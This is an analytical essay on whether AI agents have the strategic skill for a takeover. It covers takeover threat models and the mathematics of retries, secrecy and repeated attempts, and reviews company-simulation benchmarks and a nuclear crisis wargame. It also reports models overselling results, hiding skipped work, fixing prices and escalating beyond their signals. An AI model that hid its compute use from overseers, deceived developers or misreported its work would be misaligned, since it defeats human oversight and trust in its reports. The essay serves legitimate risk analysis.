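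The obvious defence is to switch off the computers. Karnofsky accepts that this would hinder the AIs, and thinks they would need somewhere safe from shutdown. They might recruit human allies to provide it, or pretend to do a company's work while using its computers for their own purposes. Either approach involves deceiving or persuading people for months without a serious mistake. This stage of Karnofsky's scenario therefore still requires strategic skill, though perhaps no more than a capable fraudster has.

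### Simple plans

One commenter on Barak and Edelman's essay accepted, for the sake of argument, that AI would have no advantage in long-term planning. The commenter replied that a very capable AI would then make short, simple plans that used the skills in which it did have an advantage, such as engineering and breaking into computer networks. Whether AI makes a better chief executive than a human would hardly matter, on this view, because an AI that wanted power wouldn't try to get it that way.

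Short plans are much more likely to succeed than long ones. If each step of a plan works 90% of the time, a ten-step plan succeeds 35% of the time and a three-step plan 73%. A short plan also has less time to be disrupted by chaos.

Barak and Edelman partly answer this in the essay. They discuss the philosopher Nick Bostrom's list of "cognitive superpowers" that an AI might develop, which includes hacking, technology research and economic productivity. They observe that engineers, scientists and middle managers do this sort of work, and that an AI could replace all of them without becoming the leader of a company or a country. That is true as long as leaders get their jobs because other people choose them, but it is less reassuring about an AI that takes power without being chosen.

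They have a better answer, which is that defenders could use the same skills. People could use AI to harden their software, and even to prove mathematically that parts of it are secure. Simple technical plans are also the ones defenders are most likely to anticipate. Such a plan works if the AI is far ahead of the defenders technically, as it would be with a decisive advantage. If the two sides are close, the outcome is more likely to depend on surprise, timing and alliances, which are matters of strategy.

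A lot depends on how far AIs' strategic skill exceeds that of humans. Carlsmith observes in *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* that the classic arguments about AI risk lean heavily on the assumption that AIs could take over very easily, by many different paths. Without that assumption, he argues, an AI's choice about whether to attempt a takeover becomes much more complicated.

Another weakness of simple plans is that they tend to cover seizing control but not keeping it, and a takeover requires both. The AI would also need political skill if it depended on human cooperation to keep power stations and chip factories running, but it would mostly need engineering skill if it had robots to do that work.

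### Retries and repeated attempts

Retries help an AI carry out a long plan much as restarts help it learn a long task. Suppose each step works 90% of the time and the AI gets one safe retry at each. A step then fails only if both tries fail, which happens 1% of the time. The chance of completing all ten steps rises from 35% to $0.99^{10}$, or 90%, with no improvement in the AI's judgement.

The retry is only worth that much if the AI notices that the step has failed and is still free to act. Let $p$ be the chance that a try works, $d$ the chance that the AI notices a failure, and $r$ the chance that the failure leaves it able to try again. Its chance of getting through one step is

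$$q = p + (1-p)\,d\,r\,p,$$

and its chance of completing ten steps is $q^{10}$. With $p = 0.9$, this gives:

| AI notices a failure | Failure leaves it free to retry | Chance of completing ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| Always | Always | 90% |
| Half the time | Always | 57% |
| Always | Half the time | 57% |
| Half the time | Half the time | 45% |
| Never | Makes no difference | 35% |

Weak feedback lowers $d$. An AI can easily tell that a program has crashed, but it may not notice that an official has begun to suspect something, because the official may stay friendly. Alert defenders lower $r$. Both numbers are likely to be well below 1 in politics and war, so second tries would help an AI much less there than in programming.

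The same reasoning applies to whole attempts. If each takeover attempt has a 5% chance of success and the attempts are independent, an AI that makes twenty of them has a $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or 64%, chance of succeeding at least once. An AI with poor strategic skill is therefore still dangerous if it can make unlimited attempts.

Now suppose that each failure has a chance $s$ of ending all further attempts, because people shut the AI down or tighten their defences enough to stop it. If $p$ is now the chance that a whole attempt succeeds, then however many attempts the AI has planned, its total chance of success cannot exceed

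$$\frac{p}{p + s(1-p)}.$$

With $p = 0.05$ and $s = 0.5$, the AI's chance of success can't exceed 9.5%, however many attempts it makes. Twenty attempts nearly reach that limit, so more would add almost nothing. If only one failure in ten ends the campaign ($s = 0.1$), the AI's chance of succeeding within twenty attempts is 33%. The defenders' response to failed attempts therefore matters about as much as the AI's skill. A government that ignores a warning shot lowers $s$, which gives an AI with poor strategic skill more chances to succeed.

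These calculations assume that the attempts fail independently, which is doubtful when copies of one model make all of them. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the model has a blind spot that ruins every attempt, and that without it each attempt has a 50% chance of success. Each attempt then has a 5% chance of success overall. But twenty attempts have only about a 10% chance of producing at least one success, even if no failure ends the campaign, because the blind spot, if present, ruins all twenty.

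This is a problem for the argument from numbers. Identical copies should find it easiest to work together, since they have the same aims and habits of thought, but they are also the most likely to make the same mistake. Several different models would be less likely to all make the same mistake, but they might have different aims, and one might report the others.

Having many agents is a handicap when a plot must stay secret. Suppose each of 10,000 agents has an independent one-in-10,000 chance of exposing the plot, through a blunder or a report to the developers. The chance that none of them does is about 37%. With 100,000 agents, it is less than one in 20,000. Adding agents therefore hurts when a single failure is enough to lose, though it helps when a single success is enough and the AI can see and survive the failures along the way.

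### Ten thousand agents on one problem

A mathematical result from September 2026 shows how much large numbers of AI agents can achieve under the right conditions. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about 90 years, nobody knew whether a smooth three-dimensional flow could break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's agents proved that it can, in a fluid that starts at rest and moves under a smooth outside force. This settled one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize.

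OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how AI agents found the proof. The company divided agents running on an unreleased model into groups, whose members could message each other and run code. The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents working at once and finished about 88 hours after the first agents started. If all of them ran for the whole period, they did about 100 years of continuous work. Another model then spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Quanta Magazine reported that this check gave mathematicians confidence in the result.

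Nearly everything in this project favoured using many agents. A wrong approach wasted only computing time. Staff gave different groups of agents different versions of the question and encouraged them to try a variety of approaches, so the groups were less likely to get stuck in the same place. One correct proof was enough, whatever mistakes the other agents made, and Lean could check whether a proof was correct. A related question about the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity, served as a useful milestone. Nearly 100 agents solved it in about 50 hours, and OpenAI then gave their solution to the agents working on Navier–Stokes.

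People made many of the decisions that resemble strategy. OpenAI's staff began with all the open Millennium problems and some easier ones. After seeing the Euler result, they chose to concentrate on Navier–Stokes and moved agents over from the other problems. Later they used Codex, the company's coding tool, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and share them with the others.

People outside OpenAI even influenced when it began the effort, which it launched after hearing a rumour that somebody had solved two Millennium problems. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) describes the resulting dispute over credit. In *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, Willison (2026) wonders whether just knowing that an unpublished solution exists could now be enough to prompt millions of dollars of spending on finding it first. Somebody planning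 a takeover would have no such hint that a workable plan exists.

Still, the staff didn't supply all the strategy. The agents kept up a difficult line of work for days, on a problem where nobody could tell them which approach would work. That is some evidence for Yudkowsky and Soares's view that skill at pursuing difficult goals generalizes. But nobody was trying to stop the agents, and a differential equation doesn't adapt to failed attempts to solve it, as an opponent could.

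Some of the work a takeover might involve could be done by making many attempts and testing the results. People can check whether a hacking attack works, as Barak pointed out, and engineers can test a machine design. An AI could put thousands of agents on such tasks and keep only what passed the tests. Defenders could do the same with their own agents, and they would have the advantage of working in the open.

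The method works poorly for winning an official's trust or choosing when to act. Ten thousand agents can draft ten thousand messages to the official, but they can't send them all and keep the best result. They would have to rank the drafts by predicting the official's reply to each, and copies of one model may all make the same mistake.

A misaligned AI would also need to get enough computing power. Axios reports that OpenAI's executives put the cost of the result in the "millions of dollars", and Willison calculates that the text the agents produced across all the problems would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public prices. Large companies can easily afford that, but an AI that spent that much on a secret project would have to hide its use of many machines from the people paying for them.

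### Would carelessness spoil a takeover?

The agents on the market in early 2026 were often careless with work that nobody could easily check. *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an April 2026 post from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, describes how they oversold results, played down problems and stopped early while claiming to have finished. Its author had mostly used two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, on hard tasks with little supervision. When asked to reproduce a published experiment and try some variations, for instance, Opus 4.5 often left out substantial parts without saying so. The author calls this pattern "apparent-success-seeking" and thinks it comes mainly from training that rewards work for looking good when graders can't easily tell whether it is good.

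The main worry in the post is that such AIs would produce plausible but worthless safety research. In the comments, one reader asked why the same sloppiness wouldn't also ruin any sufficiently complex plan for taking over the world. The reader compared such an AI to Elizabeth Holmes, who was good enough at deception to mislead investors in her blood-testing company, Theranos, for years, but never got its product to work.

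A commenter defending the post replied that it depends on why the work is sloppy. If the AI can't do better, its plots will suffer too. If it can do better but is aiming at something else, such as looking good to a grader, it may work much harder on a project it cares about. The commenter thought that AIs at the time were somewhere in between. But systems capable of a takeover would be able to run all the research and manufacturing for a robot army far stronger than the conventional militaries of early 2026. Such systems could hardly be sloppy in general, though they might still produce poor safety research, because it is harder for people to tell whether a theory of AI safety is sound than whether an army works.

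The reader wasn't persuaded. Buying equipment for an army involves many hard-to-check decisions, and other parties, including other AIs, will try to cheat the buyer. An AI that cared mainly about appearances would fail at this long before it had an army to command. On this view, AI wouldn't be running everything in the first place, because it would still be worse than people at many hard-to-check tasks.

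Experience with the models partly supports both sides. The Redwood Research author found that when a user asks one of these AIs whether it followed all the instructions, it typically admits at once that it didn't. This suggests that the AI could often have done better, or at least could have known it hadn't finished, which supports the commenter's view that part of the problem is a lack of effort. But the same post describes AI reviewers who accepted misleading accounts of another AI's work, sometimes even after the author had told them exactly what kind of cheating to look for. An AI that wanted a plot to succeed would have no reason to be fooled by its own side, so this looks more like a lack of ability.

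Those gullible reviewers would hinder a takeover that relied on numbers, because a conspiracy of thousands of agents needs accurate reports from its members, and these agents send each other flattering ones. The author had the impression that cheating became more common as more AI labour went into a task, though this may be partly because the larger tasks were different. Special instructions and separate reviewers solved about 80% of one problem and about half of another, but designing them took human judgement, which agents plotting against people would have to do without.

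Inspectors can also check only part of an army's quality in peacetime. They can test whether a robot walks and whether a factory meets its quota, but not whether the whole force would win a war against an enemy who adapts to it. Michael Howard noticed this problem with professions that are practiced only intermittently. Building the commenter's robot army would prove that its builders are excellent engineers and managers, but not that they are good generals. With a large enough lead in weapons, though, they might not need much generalship, and the commenter was imagining a very large lead.

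Much of the disagreement is about timing. The commenter had in mind systems much more capable than humans in nearly every relevant way, which might arrive within 10 or 20 years. The commenter also said that sloppy research and takeover were dangers at different stages of AI's development. The reader expected AI's abilities to remain uneven and objected to assuming otherwise. Carelessness in AIs could protect people during one period but not the next.

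In April 2026, the post gave a 70% chance that the specific faults would be much reduced within a year and a 45% chance that they would be almost gone, but said similar ones would very likely persist in work where even human experts often disagree. Grand strategy is surely work of that kind.

To make AI more useful and less careless, companies may train it on the real work that customers give it, over longer periods and with consequences in the real world. The post warns that this could accidentally lengthen the AI's horizon, as in Christiano's software example. The training would then also provide some of the long-range feedback that the hopeful argument relies on the AI not having.

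### The first dangerous agents

In another online discussion, about what a concrete takeover plan might look like, one participant suggested that AI plans wouldn't resemble human ones. People need a simple grand strategy to coordinate around, such as an invasion of northern France, the participant argued, but even a fairly weak AI can keep far more in mind. It might pursue a thousand plans at once, dropping or reviving them as things change. A second participant imagined separate plans for each country and for every influential group within it.

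The reply was that this assumes AI agents need few resources to plan. Agents built on language models are particularly weak even at medium-term planning, and at recovering when a plan goes wrong. The first and weakest agents that could threaten humanity might therefore be unusually bad at planning, need more resources than usual to do it, and do less of it.

If AI improves faster at tasks whose results can be checked than at strategy, it will probably first become dangerous through its engineering skill, while its planning still lags behind. An AI that is good at hacking, for example, could be a threat even if its judgement is poor.

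A planner this weak would still probably fail if it tried a thousand plans. If each plan has one chance in a thousand of working, and each failure has a 5% chance of exposing and ending the whole campaign, the total chance of success is about 2%. To do much better, the agent would have to pick plans whose failure nobody would notice, which takes some of the foresight it lacks.

Its successors might plan better. They would also control more of the economy and have more computers to run on if people had not reacted strongly to the early failures.

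## Experiments: AI agents running simulated companies

Barak and Edelman imagined a contest between a company with a human chief executive and a company that AI runs alone. In 2026, several groups of researchers set up one side of that contest by putting AI agents in sole charge of simulated companies.

A simulated company is a good place to test premises 1 and 2 because it reproduces much of what makes strategy hard to learn. Suppose an agent cuts its spending on customer support. It saves money the same day but loses revenue weeks later, when annoyed customers fail to renew. By then a competitor may have launched a better product, so the agent can't easily tell what drove them away. Early errors also compound, because the first customers' complaints put off the next ones. Unlike the owners of a real company, though, researchers can rerun the same year with a different agent in charge.

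### CEO-Bench

*CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) gives each agent a fictional subscription-software company called NovaMind, with $1 million in cash and no customers. The agent runs the company for 500 simulated days and is scored on the cash it has at the end. If the cash falls below zero, the company goes bankrupt and the run ends. Each simulated week, the agent can take any number of actions, such as setting prices, buying advertising, paying for research, negotiating with large customers and writing its own programs to analyse the company's records.

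The simulator contains 26 groups of customers that differ in what they will pay and how good a product they expect. The agent never sees these preferences and has to infer them from sales, cancellations and complaints. The preferences drift, the economy goes through booms and slumps, and a competitor keeps raising customers' expectations.

Chen and colleagues tested 16 models, with three runs each. These are some of the results:

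| Model | Final cash in its best run | Bankruptcies in three runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | $12.6 million | 1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $11.3 million | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $2.4 million | 1 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | $365,000 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $71,000 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | $33,000 | 2 |
| Grok 4.20 | None (lasted 59 days at most) | 3 |

The other 13 models, including those not in the table, never finished with more than the $1 million they started with. GPT-5.5 had $6.6 million partway through its best run and lost nearly all of it.

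Reporting the best of three runs makes the models look more reliable than they were. If a bankruptcy counts as zero, GPT-5.6 Sol averaged about $3.8 million. That is still a good return for an investor who can back many companies, but the two failures in three runs would matter more to an AI that gets only one attempt. There is also some doubt about Fable 5's runs. In June, Chen and colleagues noted on the project's web page that one had stopped because the model refused to continue, and that Opus 4.8 had handled some requests in the other two. The bankruptcy in the later results may be the run that stopped.

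The best agents did show some strategic skill. They forecast their cash four weeks ahead much more accurately than the weak ones, and wrote plans for what to do if things went wrong. Of these, GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 4.8 built up a large customer base early, then let it shrink to nothing well before the end, while Fable 5 kept a smaller one into the final week. Running a company down is reasonable when only the cash on the last day counts, but it gives an agent little practice for a takeover, which has to last.

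### A rule that beat every model

Chen and colleagues also wrote a simple program that uses no AI. It serves a single group of customers at fixed prices, spends $6,000 a day on improving the product for them and $750 a day on advertising, and adjusts its computer capacity to match demand. It does no market research and never negotiates. It finished with $15.8 million, more than any model.

The program had advantages that the models lacked, so its result is weak evidence that the best AI systems are worse strategists than a short list of instructions. Chen and colleagues tried 24 versions of the program, each for the full 500 days, in the same simulated world that the models faced, and reported the best one. The program also chose its advertising channels from the simulator's table of what works for each group, which the models had to work out from sales data. Each model had three runs, but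 these were separate tests, so it couldn't learn from one run to the next.

So the comparison provides little evidence about how well the models plan on a first attempt, but it does show the value of retries. With 24 retries, a program with no judgement beat systems that wrote elaborate financial forecasts. This supports the idea that feedback matters, but it also suggests that an AI could get around weak feedback by rehearsing in an accurate simulator, where it might gain as much as the program did.

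The estimated ceiling of $2.2 billion is less informative. To calculate it, Chen and colleagues assumed that the company wins and keeps all 26 groups at the highest prices they would accept, then cut the result by about half to allow for practical difficulties. They don't present this as a strategy anyone could carry out. Fable 5's best run reached about 0.6% of the ceiling and the program reached 0.7%, so comparing results with the ceiling doesn't distinguish a good strategist from a simple rule.

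### Is length the problem?

Long horizons do not seem to be the models' only difficulty. Chen and colleagues ran a shorter version of the game, lasting 50 days, and no model they tested finished with more than its starting cash. They conclude that most models are weak at coordinating decisions even towards a short-term goal.

I don't think a shorter game is simply an easier one, though.

In its best 500-day run, Fable 5 was down to about $626,000 on day 30, because it had spent heavily on growth that paid off later. Customers pay monthly, so in a 50-day game each one makes only one or two payments, and even a good manager might not earn back the cost of finding them. The 50-day result would be easier to interpret alongside the score of a company that spent almost nothing, but it does show that shortening the game isn't enough to make the models profitable.

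The competitor made a clearer difference. It reacts partly to the agent, matching a random share of any improvement the agent makes to its product, usually between a fifth and a half. When Chen and colleagues removed the competitor, the game became much easier for Claude Sonnet 4.6, the only model they tested this on. This result fits the part of premise 1 about opponents who respond.

The software around a model also affects its performance. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did worse when they ran the company through their makers' coding tools, Claude Code and Codex, where they took far fewer actions per simulated day. Chen and colleagues suspect those tools' instructions suit programming better than management. A low score can therefore understate what a model could do with better software.

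### Other companies, other failures

*YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026) puts agents in charge of a start-up that earns its income from contracts. About a third of the clients are traps whose jobs turn out to need at least three times the advertised work. *RetailBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) simulates a supermarket using real grocery records. *Business Arena* (Pan, Lian and colleagues, 2026) simulates a shop that buys and sells across borders, using real listings from Alibaba.com.

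| Simulation | Set-up | Best AI result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| YC-Bench | 12 models, one year, $200,000 to start | $1.27 million (Claude Opus 4.6, average) | Seven models lost money on average |
| RetailBench | 7 models, 180 days, 30,000 to start | 24,351 (GPT-5.5, best run) | 131,510 for a rule with access to hidden data |
| Business Arena | 15 models, ten runs each, $80,000 to start | $188,488 (Gemini 3.1 Pro, average) | $436,195 for a strategy designed by experts |

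Business Arena offers the fairest comparison, because the experts' strategy used only information that the agents could also see. The strategy estimated demand for each product, updated the estimate after every sale, and used it to decide what to buy and what to charge. It earned more than twice as much as the best model, and 51% of the models' runs lost money. The experts still had some advantage, because they knew how the simulator worked and the earnings reported are from the best of several strategies they wrote.

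The survival times in the supermarket simulation overstate how well the models did. Rent is 600 a day, so a shop with 30,000 in the bank could sell nothing and still pay its rent for 50 days. Four of the seven models lasted between 58 and 73 days. The two models that survived all 180 days finished with less than they started with.

As the feedback explanation predicts, the supermarket agents tended to choose suppliers by price, which they could see immediately, and to neglect quality, which showed up only later in returned goods and bad reviews. Customers returned 6.5% of what GPT-5.5 sold, compared with 2% for the rule with hidden data.

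Many failures in YC-Bench instead came from models not acting on lessons they had already drawn. On the seventh turn of one run, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote down a correct formula for checking whether its staff could finish a job in time, and a rule to take one job at a time. On the next turn it accepted four jobs without inspecting any of them. Grok 4.20 noted that it had a month's money left, then took a job from a client whose jobs it had never completed successfully. More feedback wouldn't obviously have helped in either case. The instructions may have contributed to Sonnet's failure, since they told every agent to run several jobs at once when possible.

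Some mistakes did not involve strategy. In YC-Bench, several models gave jobs to employees who could not finish on time, although the models could look up the amount of work and each employee's speed. In Business Arena, MiniMax M2.5 paid an average of $51,750 in fines for trading without the necessary approvals, nearly two-thirds of its starting capital.

The models also rank differently from one simulation to another. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best average in Business Arena but went bankrupt in two of its three YC-Bench runs. DeepSeek V4 Pro went bankrupt in all three of its CEO-Bench runs but was one of the two survivors in the supermarket simulation. Luck may explain some of these differences because there were so few runs, but they are still a reason not to treat a score in any one of these games as a measure of general strategic skill.

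Business Arena also shows how developers could create the missing feedback by simulating a company, which makes running it a checkable task. Pan and colleagues built a tool that traces each gain or loss back to the decision that caused it, and they suggest using the resulting intermediate rewards to train models. A second tool saves the whole state of the business so that an agent can return to a difficult moment and try something else.

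### Vending machines and the missing humans

In the second version of Vending-Bench, from the AI testing company Andon Labs, an agent starts with $500 and runs a vending machine for a simulated year, dealing with late deliveries, refund requests and some dishonest suppliers. Futurism reported that Claude Opus 4.6 finished with an average of just over $8,000 and Gemini 3 Pro with just under $5,500.

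Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a newer test, in which Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran competing vending machines and could email one another under pseudonyms. The models began to coordinate their prices, but GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. Opus 5 had the highest average balance, $11,182, which isn't comparable with the earlier scores because competition and price-fixing both affect profits.

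Feedback in Vending-Bench is fairly quick. As He and colleagues point out, an agent that sets the wrong price sees its sales fall the next day. Yet according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page, Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000, nearly eight times what Opus 4.6 made. Quick feedback during a run evidently isn't enough to reach that level. Unlike feedback in training, it doesn't change the model's weights. The agent can only read the results, make notes and adjust, so these tests measure what it learned in earlier training and how well it learns during the run.

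The $63,000 figure was calculated, not earned by anyone playing the game. The original Vending-Bench included a human result, which Aigazine reports that Kimi K2 Thinking beat. The results from CEO-Bench, YC-Bench, RetailBench and Business Arena compare models with programs and calculated limits, not with human managers. This is a serious gap because a model that captures 1% of the possible profit might still do better than most people.

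### Progress on software tasks

Measurements of AI's programming ability do have a human scale. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, records how long skilled people take to complete a set of tasks and then gives the same tasks to AI agents. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, it fits a curve to each agent's results. If a task takes a person time $t$, the agent's estimated chance of success is

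$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}},$$

where $\beta$ sets how steeply the chance falls as tasks get longer. The agent succeeds half the time when $t = h$, and METR calls $h$ the agent's time horizon. This is a measure of how much work a task involves, which is different from how long people must wait to judge the result. A programming task can take a person a week and still have tests that run in a minute.

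By this measure, progress has been very fast. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours in March 2026, with a plausible range of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR published new measurements on November 20 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks they can complete is doubling every 3.6 months.

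The trend is more reliable than the individual figures. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) varied the assumptions about how long people take and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%. But a systematic error in the human times could shift each horizon by a factor of 2.3 either way, so a 40-hour horizon could be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours. Equal multiples of task length also don't always mean equal progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks.

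METR also tested models on tasks that call for judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

### Does weak feedback explain the gap?

Together, these results look like what premise 2 predicts. AI has improved quickly at programming, where developers can check results automatically, but it remains inconsistent at running companies and poor at designing research. Newsroom America gives the same explanation.

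Philosophical arguments are hard to score because people disagree about the right answer, not because the results take years to arrive. Developers might reduce this difficulty by paying for more expert judgements, but those wouldn't tell them how a ten-year plan turns out. In the company simulations, agents get slow feedback, but they also have poor memory, make careless arithmetic errors and fail to follow through on good decisions. CEO-Bench, for instance, clears the agent's record of its actions every simulated week and leaves it only the notes it chose to keep. Better software or generally more reliable agents could fix many of these other problems without long-range feedback.

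The rapid improvement in CEO-Bench results is also a problem for the hopeful argument. OpenAI's best result rose from $33,000 with GPT-5.5 to $11.3 million with GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's rose from $71,000 with Opus 4.7 to $2.4 million with Opus 4.8 and $12.6 million with Fable 5. Either skill from other kinds of training carried over to business, as Yudkowsky and Soares would expect, or developers found ways to train for business directly, and the scores can't show which. These results predate GPT-6 Astra, so they are a poor guide to what the strongest models could do by the end of 2026.

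A better test would train a model in one simulated company and then put it in charge of a very different one. If it improved only in the first, practice in simulators would be a weak substitute for real experience. If it improved in both, that would be evidence against premise 2, at least for business.

### What a market leaves out

Even a model that excelled in all these games might be bad at conflict, because nobody in them is trying to stop it. NovaMind's competitor copies improvements according to a formula and doesn't investigate the agent's plans, form an alliance against it or have its computers switched off. YC-Bench's dishonest clients never change their methods, so an agent can beat them by keeping a blacklist and following it. The competing vending machines are closer to a real contest, because the rivals are AI models that can make and break deals, but several of them can make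 money at once.

The games barely test whether an agent can influence people. In CEO-Bench, Chen and colleagues made customers follow explicit rules about price and quality, partly because the AI-simulated suppliers in Vending-Bench could reward an agent for making unrealistic promises. This makes the scores more trustworthy, but it also means an agent can't persuade a buyer with a good argument or a convincing lie. The agent also has no need to hide its aims, because its assigned task is to make money.

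A model that did badly in these games might still be dangerous, because the games block the shortcuts that AI is best at. Pan and colleagues used file permissions to keep agents away from the simulator's code, its database and the hidden state of the market. A fair test of business skill needs these limits, but they also rule out short technical plans, such as breaking into the shop's bank account, that a poor strategist might be able to carry out instead.

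## Experiments: AI systems in simulated conflicts

In a simulated war, one side gains only what the other loses, whereas several simulated companies can make money at once. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) put Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash in charge of rival nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

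### How the crisis game works

Payne based the two fictional states loosely on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Alpha has more and better nuclear weapons, and Beta has the larger army. On every turn, each model assesses the crisis, its opponent and its own abilities, and then forecasts the opponent's next move. It then issues a public signal of what it intends to do and chooses a private action, which need not match the signal. Both sides move at the same time, so neither can wait to see what the other does.

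The models choose from 30 actions described in words. Payne gave each action a score, hidden from the models, from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war, with a first limited nuclear strike at 450. The side that chooses the higher action gains territory in proportion to the gap, and a lead of 5 points wins the game outright. Three of the seven scenarios are open-ended, with a limit of 40 turns. The other four have a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, and the side with more territory at that point wins.

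### The effect of a deadline

Leaving out the three games that models played against themselves, the results were:

| Model | Wins in open-ended games | Wins in games with a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

Luck alone probably doesn't explain the reversal. If GPT-5.2's six wins had fallen at random among its twelve games, it would have lost all four open-ended ones only about 3% of the time. But the games with deadlines also differed in other ways. In two of the four scenarios with deadlines, the leaders were also told that their government or country might not survive. GPT-5.2 also played Gemini, the weakest of the three models, in five of its eight deadline games but only one of its open-ended ones. Against Claude, though, it still lost all three open-ended games and won all three with deadlines.

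In the open-ended games, GPT-5.2 held back even while it was losing. It wrote that it wanted to regain territory without sliding into nuclear war, and its opponents learned that they could push it. Payne suspects that OpenAI's training had rewarded cautious, peaceful answers, and that the model overcame this habit when a deadline made it obvious that restraint would lose. Nobody outside OpenAI can check that explanation. If it is right, GPT-5.2 lost more because it was reluctant to escalate than because it planned badly, and a misaligned AI might not share that reluctance.

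### Deception and forecasting

At low levels of escalation, Claude's actions matched its signals 84% of the time. Above 200 on the hidden scale, it escalated further than it had signaled in 60–70% of cases. Payne considers this a sophisticated strategy of building trust and then exploiting it.

The game may have made deception less useful than that suggests. According to Payne's description of the turn order, a state sees its opponent's signal only on the following turn, when it also learns what the opponent did. A false signal then can't mislead anyone about the move it accompanies and can only affect what they expect later. (Elsewhere in the paper, Payne writes as if opponents could read signals in time.)

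GPT-5.2's late attacks surprised opponents who had watched it hold back for many turns. Payne can't tell whether it planned this or simply changed its behaviour near the deadline, but the attacks worked either way. A misaligned AI that had always cooperated would have the same advantage of surprise over its developers, even without a long-range plan.

The models also described their opponents well, partly because Payne had briefed them. On the third turn of one game, GPT-5.2 called Gemini's leader erratic and dangerously tolerant of risk, which was close to the description in its intelligence briefing. Other judgements came from watching how opponents played. For example, Claude noticed that GPT-5.2 had bluffed twice about nuclear weapons and kept doing less than it threatened.

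Claude's forecasts missed the opponent's move by 85 points on average, GPT-5.2's by 97 and Gemini's by 149. Some of the worst misses decided games. On turn 11 of a 12-turn standoff, Claude was 3.98 points ahead of GPT-5.2, which had recently made a nuclear threat without carrying it out. Claude noted that desperation might overcome GPT-5.2's reluctance, but forecast only a nuclear test (250). GPT-5.2 threatened Claude's cities (850) and won outright. In another game, Gemini wrote that GPT-5.2's habit of "crying wolf" might hide preparations for a real strike, but forecast another threat just before GPT-5.2 destroyed Gemini.

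A model can reasonably identify a danger and still forecast restraint, because each model had to predict a single move, and the most likely move can be mild even when there is a serious chance of an attack. Protecting itself against that attack matters more than the forecast, and neither Claude nor Gemini protected itself well enough to survive.

### Self-knowledge without self-correction

Every turn, the models had to assess how well they forecast their opponent's moves, judged its honesty and understood their own reasoning. In one open-ended game, GPT-5.2 wrote that it could estimate its uncertainty but hadn't turned this into better predictions. This was accurate, since its opponents' actions averaged 43 points higher than it forecast. In another game, it observed that its awareness was "not yet translating into strong corrective mechanisms". It carried on as before and lost both games.

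Claude's self-criticism had no more effect. While playing a copy of itself, Claude wrote that it "may be under-weighing the risks" of further escalation, but threatened the other side's cities on the same turn. Gemini called its reputation for unpredictability "a tool, not just a trait", but it won only four of its twelve games against the other models.

Some of this self-knowledge may have come from the characters Payne assigned to the models. Alpha's president was cautious and intellectual, and Beta's premier was unpredictable and full of bravado. When Claude wrote that its intellectual approach might make it overconfident, or Gemini described its own bravado, they may have been describing these characters. GPT-5.2's remarks about its forecasts are harder to explain that way. Payne quotes such passages but doesn't report whether the models' self-ratings rose and fell with their accuracy,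 so the evidence is anecdotal.

Still, the same thing happened in YC-Bench, where Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote itself a sensible rule and broke it on the next turn. In both cases, the model already had the feedback it needed and didn't act on it. This failing makes an AI a worse strategist, but it also weakens one reason for hope, because an AI that correctly describes itself as unreliable may attempt a takeover anyway.

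### Last-minute gambles and accidents

Half of the twelve deadline games ended within two turns of the deadline. In one, GPT-5.2 was behind Claude on the final turn of a 15-turn contest for mineral rights. It reasoned that using nuclear weapons was extremely dangerous but that the alternative was certain defeat. It launched a limited strike and won.

Under these rules, it made sense for a side that was about to lose to gamble, because a narrow defeat and a ruinous one both counted as a loss. Real governments usually have something left to protect after a defeat, but an AI that expected its developers to shut it down might have nothing to lose by gambling.

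These endings also suggest that the game rewarded boldness more than foresight. In the match between two copies of Claude, one copy was 3.95 points behind on turn 5. On turn 7 that copy threatened the other's cities, while the other chose a much milder threat, and the trailing copy won immediately. Winning is weak evidence of skill at long-range planning when a single bold move can reverse a nearly lost game.

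A separate rule made the games more violent than the models' choices alone would have. Whenever a model chose an action at the nuclear level, there was a 5–15% chance that an accident would move the action one to three steps up the scale. The game revealed the accident only to the side that had it. Accidents happened 46 times, in 18 of the 21 games, and no model told its opponent that an escalation was accidental.

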